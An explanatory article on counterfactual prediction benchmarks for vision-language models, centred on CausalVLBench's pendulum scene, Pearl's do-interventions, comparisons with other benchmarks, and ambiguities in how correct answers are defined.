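# Counterfactual prediction under do-interventions as a test of whether AI models represent mechanisms

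## Causal variables, mechanisms and interventions

Counterfactual prediction is a test of causal reasoning in AI models. The tester shows a model a picture of a small physical system, states which features affect which others, and asks what every feature would have been if one had been different. Researchers use it to find out whether the model represents the system's mechanisms (how each feature gets its value) or has only learned which features tend to appear together.

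The models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples before the question. Neither method involves further training.

*CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) tests nine vision-language models on questions of this kind. It uses terms from computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. One of its scenes, a pendulum with its shadow, is small enough to work through by hand.

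### The scene and its graph

*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the pendulum scene to study image-generating networks. A light shines from above on a hanging pendulum, which casts a shadow on the ground. The scene has four causal variables, meaning features that can vary and can act as causes or effects: pendulum angle, light position, shadow length and shadow position (where the middle of the shadow lies).

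A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The four arrows here run from pendulum angle and light position to both shadow length and shadow position. The missing arrows matter just as much. There is no arrow between light position and pendulum angle, because moving a lamp does not swing a pendulum. There is also no arrow between the two shadow variables, or from either of them to pendulum angle or light position.

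The descendants of a variable are the variables reachable from it by following arrows. Light position has two descendants, shadow length and shadow position, and shadow length has none. Every descendant in this scene is one arrow away, but longer routes are common. In another scene by Yang and colleagues, a ball in a glass raises the water level, and the level drives the flow through a hole in the side, so the flow is a descendant of ball size through the water level.

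### Mechanisms and background variables

A graph leaves open how much a shadow lengthens when the light moves. That takes a mechanism for each variable: the equation by which the variable gets its value from its direct causes and from its background variable, an influence from outside the graph. Komanduri and colleagues print the following equations for the pendulum (with symbols in place of the names used here):

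```
angle    ~ Uniform(−45, 45)        θ = angle × π/200
light    ~ Uniform(60, 145)        φ = light × π/200

length   = max(3, |9.5 cos θ / tan φ + 9.5 sin θ|)
position = (−11 + 4.75 cos θ) / tan φ + (10 + 4.75 sin θ)
```

"Light position" is actually the direction of the rays. Both it and the pendulum angle are measured in gradians, with 100 to a right angle. A pendulum at 0 hangs straight down, and a light at 100 is directly overhead. The light is to the right of the pivot at values below 100 and to the left at values above 100.

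The constants come from the geometry of the scene. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.pendulum*, a re-implementation of the scene, places the pivot 10 units across and 11 units above the ground. The pendulum is 9.5 units long, including a ball 3 units wide at its end. The program draws two parallel rays to the ground, one through the pivot and one through the far end of the pendulum. Shadow length is the distance between the points where the rays land, and shadow position is their midpoint. The minimum shadow length of 3 matches the width of the ball and keeps the shadow from vanishing when the light is overhead.

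Pendulum angle and light position have no incoming arrows. The mechanism for each passes on the value of a background variable, which the program picks at random from the ranges above. Background variables are usually called "exogenous", but *Causal Structural Hypothesis Testing and Data Generation Models* (2022) uses that word for the angle and the light themselves. The two shadow equations contain no background variable, so the angle and the light fully determine the shadow.

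*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) adds random noise to both shadow variables in its version of the scene, with a spread one tenth as large as each variable's own, so two scenes with the same angle and the same light can have different shadows. If the equation gives a shadow length of 6.9 and the measured length is 7.2, the background variable for shadow length is 0.3. Working out that value from the observed scene is called abduction, and it is the first step in computing a counterfactual. The second step is to change the variable that the question names, and the third is to recalculate the variables it affects, with the background variables kept at the values found in the first step.

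A structural causal model (SCM) combines a causal graph, an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each equation has the form Z_i = f_i(parents of Z_i, U_i), where the parents are the direct causes of Z_i and U_i is its background variable. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition and adds two conditions. The first is that the graph has no loops, so the values of the background variables determine the value of every other variable. The second is that each mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on it.

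### Setting a variable from outside

The intervention do(Z_i = z) sets the variable Z_i to the value z from outside. It replaces the equation for Z_i with the constant z and leaves every other equation and the distribution of the background variables unchanged. Because effects travel only along the arrows of the causal graph, the intervention can change only Z_i and its descendants, as *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) also stresses.

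In one scene, the pendulum hangs at 0 and the light is at 100, directly overhead. The angle φ is then a right angle, whose tangent is undefined, so the PyTorch Concepts program skips this setting. But 1/tan φ approaches 0 as the light approaches the overhead position, so 0 is the sensible value to use. The expression for length then gives 0, so the length takes its minimum value of 3, and the shadow's position is 10. These four values (0, 100, 3 and 10) are the factual state, the values the variables actually have in the scene.

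The intervention do(light = 60) changes the angle φ to 54 degrees, so 1/tan φ is about 0.727. With the pendulum at 0, the shadow's length is 9.5 × 0.727, or about 6.9. Its position is 10 − 6.25 × 0.727, or about 5.5, because moving the light to the right stretches the shadow to the left. The pendulum angle is still 0 because its equation does not contain the light. The table compares this result with those of three other interventions on the same scene.

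| | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual state | 0 | 100 | 3 | 10 |
| do(light = 60) | 0 | 60 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| do(light = 110) | 0 | 110 | 3 | 11.0 |
| do(angle = 40) | 40 | 100 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| do(shadow length = 6.9) | 0 | 100 | 6.9 | 10 |

Moving the light only to 110 shifts the shadow but does not lengthen it, because the length computed from the rays is still below the minimum of 3. So an intervention on a variable may or may not change its descendants.

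The intervention do(shadow length = 6.9) makes the shadow as long as it was with the light at 60, but the light stays at 100. The intervention removes the equation that made shadow length depend on the light, and no other equation takes shadow length as an input. It is as if somebody had painted a dark strip on the ground. The intervention is valid even though the ordinary mechanisms would never produce this scene. Yang and colleagues explain the do-operation with an even stranger example, a picture with a pendulum and a light but no shadow.

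The graph is enough to predict the result of do(shadow length = 6.9), because shadow length has no descendants and the other three values therefore stay the same. For do(light = 60), the graph shows only that shadow length and shadow position can change, and the equations are needed to calculate their new values, 6.9 and 5.5.

### Why seeing differs from doing

A long shadow is evidence about the light's position. Suppose an observer learns that the pendulum hangs at 0 and that the shadow is 6.9 long. Solving the length equation for the light's position gives two possibilities, about 60 and about 140, on opposite sides of overhead. Learning the length therefore raises the observer's probability that the light is at least 35 units from overhead from 15 in 85, or about 18 percent, to 100 percent.

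Suppose instead that the observer learns that somebody painted the strip. The shadow is just as long, but its length now reflects the painter's choice and carries no information about the light. The chance of a light that far from overhead is still 18 percent. With the pendulum at 0 in both cases, the notation keeps the two situations apart:

- P(light at least 35 from overhead | shadow length = 6.9) = 1
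- P(light at least 35 from overhead | do(shadow length = 6.9)) ≈ 0.18

Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with an example in which an observer learns only the sum and difference of two dice. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference must be 0. If someone misreports the sum as 2, the chance that the difference is 0 is still one in six.

The equals sign in a mechanism is therefore a little misleading. One can solve the length equation for the light, but the mechanism runs only from the light to the shadow, so Bareinboim and colleagues write their equations with an arrow. A correlation has no direction, and it can link two variables when neither affects the other. For example, with the pendulum at 0, a shadow centred at 5.5 is always 6.9 long because one light fixes both values, but moving the shadow's centre to 5.5 would not change its length.

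A system that had learned only the correlations would have no way to tell these cases apart. *De-Biasing Generative Models using Counterfactual Methods* (2022) predicts that a model without causal structure, told to change the shadow's position in this scene, would probably move the sun to match. Yang and colleagues ran this type of experiment with a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers, one set for each causal variable, and redraws the picture from them. A layer in between passes changes from causes to effects. When they fixed the numbers for pendulum angle, the redrawn shadows moved and stretched as physics requires. In a comparison network without the causal layer, changing the numbers for an effect sometimes left the whole picture unchanged. This differs from the predicted failure, in which the sun moves, and the evidence is a set of sample pictures rather than a count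 of errors. But it suggests that a network can reproduce the scene well without keeping causes and effects separate.

### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. Each has a counterpart in the pendulum scene.

- **Association:** the pendulum hangs at 0 and the shadow is 6.9 long, so where is the light? It is at about 60 or about 140, with equal probability.
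- **Intervention:** if someone moves the light to 60, how long will the shadow be? That depends on the pendulum angle, which the question leaves open, and the answer is a spread of lengths from 3 to about 11.4.
- **Counterfactual:** the pendulum hung at 0, the light stood at 100 and the shadow was 3 long. How long would the shadow have been had the light stood at 60? It would have been 6.9.

According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions typically concern the future effects of an action, while counterfactual questions concern how something that has already happened could have gone differently. The details of the particular case are therefore evidence for answering a counterfactual question. In the pendulum scene, the angle in that case narrows a range of possible lengths to one.

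Questions at the three levels can also have very different answers, even when they concern the same facts. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug does harm on average, since 25 percent of patients would survive if everyone had to take it and 40 percent would survive if nobody could. Yet 74 percent of the patients who take it survive, against 32 percent of those who do not, because doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a certain symptom. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease ever show that symptom, and they tend to survive anyway. At the counterfactual level, only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. This figure is far below 25 percent because dying untreated is evidence that a patient had no resistance, and the drug helps nobody without it.

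Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* places counterfactual questions above interventional ones, and interventional questions above questions of association. Anyone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below. The reverse does not hold, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove for almost all structural causal models. In the note's own example, sales records from a time of stable prices cannot be used to predict what customers will do when the price doubles. Similarly, a controlled experiment cannot establish what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug, because nobody can rerun that patient's past.

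## How the question is put to a model

In the counterfactual prediction task of CausalVLBench, a vision-language model receives an image, a written description of the scene and a question about a change that never took place. It does not receive the exact numbers or full set of equations that came with the earlier pendulum questions.

Komanduri and colleagues define the task formally. It starts from an image V, a causal graph G, the factual values z_1 to z_n of the n causal variables, and an intervention do(Z_i = z*). The model has to predict all n values as they would have been under the intervention:

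```
(ẑ_1, …, ẑ_n) = M(I, V, Q)
```

M is the model, and the hats mark its predictions. The instructions I describe the variables and the graph, while the question Q contains the factual values and the intervention. Neither contains the structural equations. The answer must cover every variable, including those that stay the same and the one set by the intervention.

### The pendulum prompt

The instructions describe the picture and list the values that each variable can take. Pendulum angle, light position and shadow position can be left, center or right. Shadow length can be short, medium or long. Four numbered rules then put the causal graph into words. Slightly shortened, they are:

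1. A change in pendulum angle changes both shadow length and shadow position. It does NOT change light position.
2. A change in light position changes both shadow length and shadow position. It does NOT change pendulum angle.
3. Shadow length does NOT affect any other variable.
4. Shadow position does NOT affect any other variable.

For the scene with a vertical pendulum and an overhead light, the question would give the factual state as pendulum angle center, light position center, shadow length short and shadow position center. It would then ask for the final values of all four variables if the light position "had been changed from" center to right. If the categories divide each variable's range into equal thirds, the correct answer is pendulum angle center, light position right, shadow length medium and shadow position left.

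To answer, the model first has to apply the rules, which keep the pendulum at center. The question sets the light to right. Shadow length and shadow position remain open, with nine possible combinations. Read literally, the second rule also excludes the shadow's present values, short and center, which leaves four. That reading is not always safe, since moving the light to 110 in the worked scene left the length at 3. To choose among the four, the model needs to know already that a shadow falls on the side away from the light and roughly how far a light at this angle stretches it, because the prompt doesn't explain either.

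A question about the shadow itself is much easier. As with the painted strip, the answer follows from the graph alone, so a model can get it right without representing anything about light.

The prompt describes the factual state in words, so the model does not have to read it from the image. The image adds only details that the categories leave out, such as the light's exact position within the "center" range. This separates prediction from perception, but it also means that a model might answer without using the image.

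The few-shot prompts contain two, four or eight randomly chosen examples. Each example has an image, a question and the full correct answer, so the examples are the only part of the prompt that shows how large an effect is. Komanduri and colleagues also try two variants of the prompt. In one, they leave out the causal rules. In the other, they first ask the model to locate the objects and reason step by step about how each variable would change, then add that reasoning to the prompt and ask for the final values.

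### Water Flow and Causal Circuit

The second scene, Water Flow, is the leaking glass with the ball in it. Ball size affects water level, which affects water flow. A fourth variable, hole position, affects only the flow. A model that raises the water after the ball grows but doesn't change the jet has missed the last step in the chain. Ball size can be small, medium or large, and the hole can be at the bottom, middle or top. The printed template assigns the values left, middle and right to water level, but these indicate distance from the glass, which suits the jet.

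Unlike the shadow in the pendulum equations, the water level has a background variable:

```
level = (ball radius)³ + h
```

The radius runs from about 0.17 to 1.13 in the simulator's units. The term h varies at random from 1.0 to 3.9 and appears to stand for the water already in the glass. Replacing the smallest ball with the largest raises the level by about 1.45, a third of its full range. The level can therefore be lower in a glass with the largest ball and little water (about 2.5) than in one with the smallest ball and plenty of water (about 3.9). Because the level depends on both ball size and the amount of water, a correct counterfactual has to keep the amount of water from the factual scene. The stated factual level is evidence of that amount.

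Komanduri and colleagues report interventions on ball size, hole position and water level, but none on water flow. Every variable they intervene on in this scene has at least one descendant, so the graph alone is never enough to determine the answer. In the pendulum scene, the graph alone is enough for two of the four variables.

Causal Circuit shows a robot arm above three buttons, coloured red, green and blue, and three lights in the same colours. The arm can touch one button or none, and each light is on or off. Under its rules, the arm's position determines which button it presses, and each button affects the light of its own colour. The green or blue light can also activate the red one, and no light affects the arm.

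Nothing in everyday physics makes a green light switch on a red one. Komanduri and colleagues call the Causal Circuit graph "induced", in contrast to the natural laws behind the other two scenes. General knowledge of the world therefore does little to help a model work out which light affects which, and the written rules matter more. Because each light is only on or off, the model also needs to know little about the size of an effect. So Causal Circuit mostly tests whether a model can follow stated rules, whereas the pendulum also requires some knowledge of how shadows behave.

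The simulator behind Causal Circuit is less tidy than the prompt because it draws each light's brightness at random. For the green and blue lights, the average is 0.2 when the light's button is untouched and 0.8 when it is fully pressed. The red light's average depends on its own button and the brightness of the other two lights, up to a maximum. Komanduri and colleagues kept only the roughly 5,000 images that agree with the graph, such as those with the arm over the green button and the green and red lights on.

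### From simulator values to questions

The original pendulum and Water Flow datasets contain 7,000 and 8,000 images, respectively. All three simulators produce continuous values. Komanduri and colleagues convert these into named categories, which they insert into the prompt template. The paper does not give the boundaries between categories. Named categories make answers easy to check, because the model's answer only has to be compared with the correct category. They also hide detail, since two shadows of different lengths can both count as medium.

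Komanduri and colleagues split each dataset into two pools, with 40 percent of the samples for solved examples and 60 percent for test questions. Each prompt includes at most eight solved examples, and each run draws 1,000 test questions at random. They average three runs for every setting, except for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they ran once because of usage limits.

### Two companion tasks

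CausalVLBench has two other tasks, causal structure inference and intervention target prediction. In causal structure inference, the model gets no rules and must infer the causal graph. For every ordered pair of variables, it answers yes or no to whether the first directly causes the second to change, which makes twelve questions for four variables. One version shows a single image and another shows the scene before and after an intervention. In intervention target prediction, the model gets the rules and a before-and-after pair of images, but no written values, and must reason back from the effects to name the variable that changed first. If both the light and the shadow have moved, for instance, the answer is the light, because a shadow cannot move a light. A model could succeed at either task even if it had the direction of shadows wrong, because only counterfactual prediction requires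 it to give the resulting values. Two of the nine models recovered the pendulum's graph perfectly from single images, so the written rules for that scene give them little they could not infer.

### Other ways of asking

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) posed counterfactual questions about physical scenes before general-purpose vision-language models existed. It has 20,000 generated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop, and more than 300,000 questions, of which 37,253 are counterfactual. A typical counterfactual question asks what will happen without the gray object and lists up to four events, such as a collision between two of the remaining objects. The model has to judge each event separately. Removing an object changes more than setting a single variable does, because the object's position, speed and collisions all disappear together.

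Some of these questions need no counterfactual reasoning. If the removed object never touched anything, the other objects move exactly as they did in the video, so a description of the video gives the answer. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) reports that its model, Aloe, answered 75 percent of all counterfactual questions correctly, but only 59.8 percent of those in which the removed object does hit something and a description is not enough. That is still well above chance, but the drop suggests that a test could overstate a model's counterfactual reasoning if much of the counterfactual scene repeats the factual one, as in the questions about the pendulum's shadow. CLEVRER remains in use, and *Asking the World* (2026) evaluates its system on 1,000 of the videos.

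CoPhy, a dataset described by the French laboratory LIRIS, makes the background variables harder to find. It shows the model one run of a physical scene from beginning to end, then the starting position again with an object moved or removed. The model has to predict how the second run ends. No single frame reveals the masses, friction or direction of gravity, so the model must infer them from the first run. These are background variables, like the water already in the glass, but CoPhy gives no clues to their values in words.

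*CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses photographs instead of simulations. It treats one object's effect on another as a variable F_ij, and do(F_ij = 0) switches that effect off. One of the 100 photographs shows a man catching a frisbee, and a question of this type might be what the frisbee would do if he let go. Both objects stay in the scene and only the interaction between them ends, whereas removing an object, as in CLEVRER, ends all its interactions.

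GPT-5.1 wrote the CCRV-Bench questions from relationships that human reviewers had checked against the photographs, and it was instructed not to reveal the outcome. The tested model replies in its own words, and GPT-5.1 judges whether the reply identifies the right objects, mechanism and outcome. Each of these earns credit only if the ones before it are correct. This format can cover almost any everyday scene, but there are no equations behind the photographs, so the answers are qualitative and grading them requires judgement.

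Two other benchmarks let the model choose from fixed answers. *CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 rendered three-dimensional scenes, eight based on physical laws and eleven on invented rules, such as a cube whose volume is always 1.5 times that of a ball. Its intervention questions use three of the physical scenes (a mirror, a convex lens and a magnet). The model sees a few images, reads a question about what will happen after one variable is changed, and picks the outcome from a list. According to Liu and colleagues, the images contain the evidence for the correct choice, so a model could succeed by looking carefully. In CausalVLBench, by contrast, the single image shows only the factual state.

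*DMC-CF* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses yes-or-no questions about 1,614 real videos. In one video, a block slides along a rough board and comes to rest. A question might ask whether the block would keep sliding if the board were perfectly smooth, and the answer is yes. To make the answer no, Zhang and colleagues replace the assumption with a condition that already held in the video. Harder questions add a second assumption that reverses the outcome again, such as a hand stopping the block halfway. The correct answers come from a causal graph of the events, which the tested model is not given.

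When a question has only two possible answers, a bias toward one of them can be mistaken for skill. One version of Qwen3-VL was right on 92 percent of the single-assumption questions whose answer was no, but on only 43 percent of those whose answer was yes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it tends to answer no when something in the question conflicts with the video. To limit what a model can gain by guessing, CLEVRER scores whole questions as well as individual events, and counts a question as correct only if the model gets every listed event right. Random choices get half of the individual events right but only about 10 percent of whole questions.

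The table compares what each benchmark puts in front of the model.

| Benchmark | Causal graph | Factual values | Equations | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVLBench, Komanduri and colleagues | Yes, as written rules | Yes, in words | No | A named value for each of four variables |
| Causal3D, Liu and colleagues | No | Only in the images | No | A choice from a list of outcomes |
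| CCRV-Bench, Gao and colleagues | No | Only in the photograph | No | Free text |
| DMC-CF, Zhang and colleagues | No | Only in the video | No | Yes or no |
| CLEVRER, Yi and colleagues | No | Only in the video | No | A judgement on each of up to four events |

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, object to putting the graph in the prompt. They accept that fixed scenes with predefined relationships help to isolate particular dependencies, but think such scenes are not enough to test how models handle real scenes full of interacting objects. In their benchmark, experts draw a graph for every question, and a language model uses it to grade the tested model's explanation. Their criticism covers both CausalVLBench and Causal3D. It fits CausalVLBench's counterfactual task well, but Causal3D's prompts for finding the graph give only the variables, and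 the model has to supply the arrows.

Supplying the graph and the factual values does make a model's errors easier to diagnose. If a model misjudges the pendulum's shadow after reading the rules and the starting values, misperception is an unlikely explanation. A wrong answer about a photograph or a video could come from a misread scene, a missing causal link or a mistaken idea of the effect. Cui presents CausalPool, a video dataset that separates out errors of perception in another way, by including questions about what happened in a video as well as what would have happened.

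## What counts as the correct answer

In CausalVLBench, the correct answer comes from the simulator, whose equations give a number for every variable after the intervention. Each number falls into a named category, and Komanduri and colleagues count a predicted value as correct only if it matches that category exactly. They also expect predictions to give accurate values for the intervened variable's descendants and to leave its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes) unchanged.

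This criterion gives a single right answer only if the wording of the question singles out one result. For many questions, it does not.

### Categories that hide differences

Suppose the pendulum hangs at 0 under an overhead light, and an intervention moves the light from center to right. The equations take a number for the light, but "right" covers a range of numbers. The calculations below again assume that the categories divide each variable's range into equal thirds, so "right" means any setting from 60 to about 88. At 60 the shadow is 6.9 long, which counts as medium, but at 88 it has the minimum length of 3, which counts as short.

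The table shows the results for every light setting, with the pendulum still at 0.

| Light category | Exact setting | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 60 to 64 | medium | left |
| right | 64 to 76 | short | left |
| right | 76 to 88 | short | center |
| center | 88 to 117 | short | center |
| left | 117 to 132 | short | center |
| left | 132 to 136 | short | right |
| left | 136 to 145 | medium | right |

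So the question has three correct answers. The earlier answer, a medium shadow on the left, is correct only if the light moves nearly all the way to 60. If the simulator picks settings evenly from the "right" category, that answer is correct about 13 percent of the time. A short shadow on the left is correct about 43 percent of the time, and a short shadow at center about 44 percent. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the optics would get the full answer wrong more than half the time. There are also three correct answers if the light moves to the left, but only one if it moves to center.

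The image doesn't determine the correct answer, because it shows where the light is, and the missing number is where the light would have been. Abduction can't supply that number either, because it works from the facts of the scene, which don't include it.

Different boundaries would change the percentages without removing the problem. The shadow moves from the left category to the center category when the light reaches about 76 if the pendulum is at 0, but about 70 if the pendulum is at 10, so no fixed boundary between light categories can match both.

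In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the numerical version, each kind is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. Setting the total to medium makes the probability of heart disease 0.8 if LDL is the high one, but 0.1 if HDL is. The probability without any intervention is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium can either raise or lower the risk.

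Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They discuss four ways to answer a question about its effect:

- give the whole range of possible effects
- put probabilities on the underlying values and average over them
- answer "can't tell"
- give just one of the possible effects

They consider the last answer misleading if nothing indicates that other results were possible. They point out that a randomized trial of total cholesterol would produce this kind of answer, because the trial would not show that the result depended on how the total changed. An answer key made by running a simulator once at one hidden setting has the same weakness.

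An ambiguous manipulation can still have some definite effects. In another version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so setting the total to medium gives a probability of 0.3 whichever kind is high. The effect on a disease that HDL alone causes still depends on how the total is set. In the pendulum scene, moving the light to the right leaves the pendulum at center for every setting, so the pendulum's position has one correct answer.

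Research on causal abstraction addresses the more general question of when a coarse model can stand in for a detailed one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, propose a test that computes the coarse result of a detailed intervention in two ways. The first is to carry out the intervention in the detailed model and then translate the result into coarse terms. The second is to translate the intervention into coarse terms and then work out its result in the coarse model. The two results must agree for every intervention that the detailed model allows.

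The pendulum categories fail this test. With the pendulum at 0, the first route gives a medium shadow on the left for do(light = 60) and a short one at center for do(light = 88). By the second route, both interventions become do(light = right), for which the coarse model can give only one result. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against merging settings with different outcomes into a single value.

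Merging is harmless when the differences have no effect. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters see some combination of two campaign advertisements. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups that respond differently to the advertisements, and keeps only the number of votes from each group. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) uses a similar example to show that such a model captures the causal mechanism without loss. But Beckers and Halpern stress that the model works only if nobody intervenes on individual voters, because it is unclear what changing one person's vote would correspond to in the coarse model. The pendulum prompt has the opposite problem, because its coarse intervention has no definite counterpart in the detailed model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also notes that a high-level model may not support every intervention, because some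 may not be well defined.

In both frameworks, the modeler lists the interventions that count. A tester could therefore give the question one answer again by declaring that "right" always means a setting of 60. Otherwise, the answer depends partly on how the simulator picks its settings. Beckers and Halpern show that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between two causal models, and the same could happen here. If nearly all the "right" settings lay between 80 and 88, a short shadow at center would almost always match the answer key, and the question would seem well defined. An AI model could then learn the answer from a few solved examples without learning anything about shadows.

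### Rules that mislead

Under the first rule in the Water Flow prompt, a change in ball size "causes the water level to change". The exact level does change, but its category often stays the same.

The level is the cube of the ball's radius plus the amount of water already in the glass. Before scaling, the radius is a whole number from 5 to 34, which the simulator divides by 30. Going from 5 to 15 turns a small ball into a medium one, and it raises the level by

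```
(15/30)³ − (5/30)³ ≈ 0.12
```

The levels range from about 1.0 to 5.4, so equal categories would each be about 1.45 wide. The rise of 0.12 moves the level into a new category for only 3 of the 30 possible amounts of water. Across all pairs of small and medium balls and all amounts of water, replacing the small ball with the medium one changes the category in about 16 percent of cases. Replacing a small ball with a large one does so in about 62 percent, because the effect depends on the cube of the radius and is much greater for large balls.

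When the ball goes from small to medium, a model will therefore usually be wrong if it follows the rule literally and picks a new category for the water level, and right if it ignores the rule and repeats the old level. The pendulum's second rule has the same fault. With the pendulum at 0, moving the light from overhead to anywhere between 76 and 88 changes neither of the shadow's categories.

Readers cannot check the answer key for the flow from the paper alone, because the printed equation contains a symbol, h_w, that Komanduri and colleagues do not define. It may stand for the height of the hole, which otherwise does not appear in the equation.

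Under the second rule in Causal Circuit, turning on the green or blue light "can indirectly activate" the red one. The word "can" leaves open whether it would do so in a particular scene. The simulator draws the red light's brightness at random, and even when the green light is fully lit, the red light is below half brightness in one out of sixteen draws.

A counterfactual can have a definite answer even when the system is random. Qualcomm's *CausalCircuit*, the documentation for the original dataset, explains that a scene generated after an intervention keeps the noise of every variable that was not intervened on. The red light's noise then determines whether that light would have come on. The labels "on" and "off" reveal very little about this noise, although the exact brightness in the image could reveal more. Komanduri and colleagues kept only images that agree with the graph, which suggests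 that by "can" they mean "does".

The rules also say what happens when a light is turned on, but not when it is turned off. Suppose the arm is touching the green button, the green and red lights are on, and the question is what would happen if the green light were turned off. In the simulator, the red light would usually go off too, because it has lost its main cause. A model that relies only on the written rules has no basis for that answer.

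The printed prompts also have smaller faults. The Water Flow prompt has four variables but only three lists of values. The list labelled "water level" suits the jet, so the water level itself has none. Exact matching could therefore reject "high" if the answer key uses another word. The factual state contains one word from the missing scale and solved examples may contain others, so the problem is worst in zero-shot prompts. In Causal Circuit, the blue light has no list, but any reader could guess "on" and "off" from the other two lights. The pendulum question has markers for two images, but the task uses one. Some of these faults may exist only in the printed templates, not in the prompts the models received.

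### When the question changes an effect

In the same pendulum scene, what would have been different if the shadow had been 6.9 long instead of 3? Under the surgical reading, the light stays where it is, as with the painted strip. Under the backtracking reading, the shadow became longer in the ordinary way, so its causes must have been different too.

| Reading | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
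|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 0 | 100 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Backtracking, only the light differs | 0 | 60 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Backtracking, only the light differs | 0 | 140 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| Backtracking, both causes differ | 24 | 76 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

Unlike the surgical reading, which has one answer, backtracking has many, because the light could have been on either side, or the pendulum and the light could each have been slightly different.

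The philosopher David Lewis argued for holding the past fixed by default in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). In one of his examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so it seems that Jack would refuse if Jim asked him for help today. But Jim is too proud to ask so soon after a quarrel. So perhaps, if Jim asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help.

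Lewis accepted that people sometimes reason in this second way, but thought it takes a special context and usually comes with telltale phrasing, such as "there would have to have been no quarrel". Ordinarily, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the supposed event and imagine a small "miracle" that brings the event about. This default also matters for Lewis's theory of causation, which defines causes in terms of counterfactuals. If a longer shadow implied a different light, it would also imply a different shadow position, and shadow length would wrongly count as a cause of shadow position.

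Pearl's do-operation leads to a similar reading by treating the change as an action. Someone considering painting a longer shadow wants to know what the paint would do, and the paint would not move the lamp. Replacing the equation for the shadow's length has the same role as Lewis's miracle.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes backtracking by keeping every equation intact and changing the background variables instead. A probability distribution links the actual background values to alternative ones, and it can favor alternatives close to the actual values. To answer a question, one finds the alternatives compatible with both the factual state and the supposed change, then runs the unchanged equations on them.

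The result depends on how one measures closeness. In the pendulum scene, lengthening the shadow to 6.9 takes a shift of 40 units if only the light changes, or about 24 units each if the light and the pendulum both change. Splitting the change is closer if the measure adds squared distances, but moving only the light is closer if it counts how many causes differ. A question intended as backtracking therefore needs to specify a closeness measure, while one intended as surgical does not.

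Experiments suggest that people use both readings. In *Do We "do"?*, Sloman and Lagnado (2005) described simple systems to participants, such as a rocket ship in which the movement of one part causes another to move. When something prevented the second part from moving, people tended to answer that the first would still be moving. They were less inclined to say this when they learned only that the second part was not moving. This surgical pattern appeared when the wording made the intervention explicit.

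In *Two Causal Theories of Counterfactual Conditionals*, Rips (2010) asked participants what would have been true of a machine's components if another component had behaved differently, including components earlier in the causal chain. Their answers matched neither of the two theories tested, one of which was the surgical account, and participants sometimes reasoned back from the changed component to its causes.

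*Back on Track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) helps to reconcile these findings by varying the order of the questions. People backtracked more often if they first had to consider what would have caused the counterfactual event. When asked directly about its effects, most people did not backtrack. The surgical reading therefore seems to be a common default that an earlier question can easily override.

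By CausalVLBench's standard, a model is wrong if it moves the light in response to a question about the shadow, because ancestors should keep their values. The answer may still be reasonable as an interpretation of the English. Backtracking is also consistent with the prompt's rule that shadow length affects no other variable, since a model can treat a longer shadow as a sign that the light was somewhere else without treating the shadow as a cause of the light's position.

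Other parts of the prompt support the surgical reading, but not consistently. "Had been changed" suggests that someone made the change, which "had been longer" would not. The step-by-step version suggests this even more clearly by referring to "the desired manipulation". But the instructions also mention "a variable that will change", which sounds like a forecast, while the poster by Komanduri and colleagues describes the question as retrospective.

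Exact matching cannot distinguish a model that backtracks competently from one that makes incoherent predictions. Suppose the question changes the shadow length from short to medium under an overhead light. One model predicts that the light would be on the right and the shadow on the left, while another predicts that both would be on the right. With the pendulum vertical, the equations can produce the first scene but not the second. Both models get the light and the shadow position wrong, so they earn the same score. Checking whether the four predicted values are consistent with each other would distinguish them. This concern is mostly theoretical for the stronger models in CausalVLBench, whose near-perfect scores on questions about the shadow show that they rarely predict a change in the light's position.

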